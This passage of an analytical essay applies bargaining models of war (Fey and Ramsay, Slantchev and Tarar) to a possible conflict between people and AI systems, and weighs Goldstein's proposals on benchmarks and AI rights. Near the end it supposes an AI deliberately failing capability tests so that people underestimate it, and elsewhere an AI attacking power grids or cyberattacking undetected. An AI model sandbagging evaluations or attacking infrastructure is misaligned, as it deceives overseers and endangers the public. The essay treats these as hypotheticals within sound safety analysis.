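Leaders may also fail to draw the inferences that Alice and Bob draw. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) analyses players who know how strong their rivals tend to be but do not connect a rival's strength with their own chance of winning. Suppose two countries each have resources worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. The winner of a war takes everything left after a cost of 5. A rich country has a 90% chance of beating a poor one and a 50% chance of beating another rich one.

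A rich country that reasons correctly values war at 91.5, less than the 100 it already has. A rich country that instead multiplies its average chance of winning by the average spoils gets 101.5 and prefers to fight, because it overlooks that the rival with the most to take is also the hardest to beat. People could make the same mistake about an AI whose data centres are both a valuable prize and the source of its strength.

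### Offers that a strong opponent refuses

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) object that Fey and Ramsay's conditions let one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In one of their examples, war is worth 0.25 to each side, and the settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The side with 0.2 would do better by fighting, but its opponent prevents war by choosing to negotiate. War never happens in this game even when both sides know everything, so its absence is not evidence about whether optimism causes war.

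In the standard model of a crisis, one side makes an offer and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose people are bargaining with an AI that has little of the prize and wants more. The AI knows whether its chance of winning a war is 70% or 30%, but people consider the two equally likely. Each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. A strong AI, with the 70% chance, will therefore accept any offer of at least 60% of the prize, and a weak one will accept any offer of at least 20%.

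Offering 0.6 guarantees peace and leaves people with 0.4. Offering 0.2 leaves them with 0.8 if the AI is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.2 to them if it is strong. The average is 0.5, so people who care only about their average share will make the low offer and accept a 50% risk of war. They would make it whenever the chance that the AI is strong was below:

(0.7 − 0.3)/(0.7 − 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2/3

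Fey and Ramsay anticipated this kind of example and reply that once the AI refuses, people know it is strong and would want to improve the offer, but the rules of the game do not let them. Slantchev and Tarar answer that a refusal may not reveal exactly how strong the AI is. If the AI could have any of three strengths, people might respond to a refusal with a middling offer, which the strongest AI would refuse too. And if people could always prevent war by continuing to talk, they would never have to concede anything.

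They also explain why a crisis differs from a bet. In a bet, a player with a strong hand wants to look weak, while one with a weak hand has no reason to bet. In a crisis, a weak side can gain by threatening war if its opponent gives way, so a threat is poor evidence that the side making it is strong. A side can make its threat more believable by taking a real risk of war, but that sometimes leads to war. This difference is a convincing reason to doubt that AIs and humans would learn each other's strength as smoothly as Alice and Bob do.

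### Wars without mutual optimism

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, reply that Slantchev and Tarar define optimism differently for the two sides. The side that makes the offer is "optimistic" if it expects the other to accept, whatever it thinks its chance of winning is. Only the other side has private information, so Fey and Ramsay think only that side can be optimistic in the proper sense.

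They then drop the condition that both sides must choose to fight. They find that if either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither necessary for war nor always sufficient. They compare this to an office that two students share, where either can turn on the light. The light may be on when both are in, but it may also be on when only one is.

Two countries can go to war even if both are pessimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, give an example in which each country has a one-in-three chance of having a secret weakness. A country without the weakness has a 65% chance of beating a country with it, and in any other war each side has a 50% chance. Peace gives each country half the prize. Suppose that each country loses the equivalent of 10% of the prize by fighting. A country without the weakness has a 55% chance of winning on average,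 so war seems to be worth only 45% of the prize to it.

But suppose the country expects every sound opponent to attack. Its own decision then affects whether there is a war only if the opponent is vulnerable. War against a vulnerable opponent is worth 0.55, so the country attacks. If both countries reason this way, war breaks out in eight cases out of nine. The same example has a peaceful solution in which neither country expects an attack or makes one, so the outcome depends as much on what the countries expect of each other as on their strength.

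Much of this dispute is about what counts as "mutual optimism". Both pairs of researchers accept that private information can lead rational sides to war, which is enough to support Goldstein's warning. He describes a war in which each side overestimates its chance of victory, but war could also start because people make a low offer as a gamble, or attack because they expect the AI to attack.

### Which assumptions fit humans and AIs

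The condition that both sides must choose to fight is a poor fit for conflict between an AI and people. An AI could attack a power grid without anyone's consent, and people could try to switch off its data centres without warning. Fey and Ramsay's later models, in which either side can start a war, are therefore closer to the case Goldstein has in mind. In those models, war is possible whenever one side might have information that makes it optimistic.

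One side might also not know that a war was about to start. A cyberattack can go on for weeks before the victim notices, and by then it may be too late for the victim to learn anything from the attacker's willingness to fight.

It is harder to judge whether AIs and humans would share starting beliefs. Economists often assume that rational people with the same information would reach the same conclusions. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that their proof depends critically on this assumption, and that war may become possible without it. An AI that learned from human writing might start with much the same beliefs about war as people. But its later training could give it quite different ones, which neither evolution nor shared history would have corrected. When Goldstein says that AIs and humans may analyse evidence differently, he is in effect rejecting the economists' assumption.

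If he is right, each side also learns less from the other's behaviour. An AI that sees people preparing to fight would become more cautious if it concluded that they know something it doesn't, but it might conclude instead that they have always overrated themselves.

### Would better measurement make war less likely?

Goldstein recommends more robust benchmarks, particularly for abilities that matter in war, and more research on interpretability, which studies what goes on inside AI systems. He also suggests war games that involve AI, and designing AIs to analyse data in ways similar to human reasoning. Slantchev and Tarar's model supports the general idea, because if a test could show people whether the AI was strong or weak, they would know which offer to make instead of having to gamble.

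Shared evidence can help two sides reach a deal even if they start from different beliefs. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the prize. A is as confident as if it had won 16 of 20 war games, and B is as confident as if A had won only 4 of 20. If they then watch A win 13 of 20 new games, A puts its chance of victory at 72.5% and B puts it at 42.5%, which is too far apart for a deal. If they instead watch A win 65 of 100 games, their estimates are 67.5% and 57.5%, which is close enough for a deal.

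This works only if both sides think the games resemble a real war. The experts in SaferAI's pilot study disagreed about a similar question for hacking tasks. A benchmark meant to prevent war therefore needs predictive validity that both sides accept, but an AI might distrust a test that only people designed.

Whether a deal is possible also depends on who gets the results. Suppose people and an AI both think the AI has a 30% chance of winning, but its true chance is 60%. If both find out, they can still make a deal, though people will have to offer at least 0.48 instead of 0.24. If only the AI finds out, their estimates differ by 30 points and no deal is possible.

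An example from Fey and Ramsay's 2019 paper shows a less obvious danger. Each of two countries is equally likely to be able to attack with a new weapon, only defend against it, or do neither. A country that can attack has a 90% chance of beating one that can do neither, but only a 30% chance of beating one that can defend. In any other war, each side has a 50% chance. Peace gives each country half the prize. The table shows how many of the nine equally likely pairings end in war if each country loses 0.05 by fighting.

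| What the countries know | Pairings that end in war |
|---|---|
| Each knows only its own type | 5 |
| One of them also knows the other's type | 7 |
| Both know both types | 4 |

When each country knows only its own type, two defenders stay at peace. A defender would win 57% of wars across all types of opponent, but it knows that an attacker would start a war whatever it decides. Its decision therefore matters only against the other types, and against them it has a 50% chance of winning.

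If one country learns the other's type, it will no longer use the weapon against a defender. The uninformed defender's decision now matters against attackers too. Because the defender usually beats attackers, it starts a war without knowing which type it faces. Two defenders can then fight a war that both would have avoided if they had known each other's type. The four wars that remain under full information happen because the example fixes the peaceful division at half each. The countries could avoid those too if they could bargain over the division and trust each other to keep to it.

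Publishing test results is therefore safer in this respect than letting one side study the other in secret. But each side has reasons to hide some of its strength in any test. If an AI demonstrated a weakness, a government would repair it, just as KataGo's developer began training against the ring attack once it was known. People would also want to hide their best defences from the AI.

Tests are better at catching an AI that exaggerates its strength than one that hides it. A weak AI cannot take over AISI's Zero Energy network by pretending to be strong, if the test has no shortcut. A strong AI can therefore prove part of its strength by passing, without the risk of war involved in the signals that Slantchev and Tarar describe. But it can also fail on purpose, perhaps because it fears new restrictions or wants to attack by surprise. People who believed that the failure was real would then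 be too confident of winning a war and offer the AI too little.

Even an accurate test that everyone believes could make war more likely if it showed that AI was about to become much stronger, because Goldstein's other main cause of war is that neither side can rely on a bargain when power is shifting.

Some of his other proposals do not depend on measuring strength. One is to encourage trade by giving AIs property and contract rights, which Salib and Goldstein discuss further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?* quotes Goldstein as saying that such rights give AIs "skin in the game". In the bargaining model, trade that a war would cut off has much the same effect as a larger *d*. If such trade raised the losses from war from 20% to 30% of the prize, the two sides could disagree by up to 43 percentage points instead of 25 and still make a deal.
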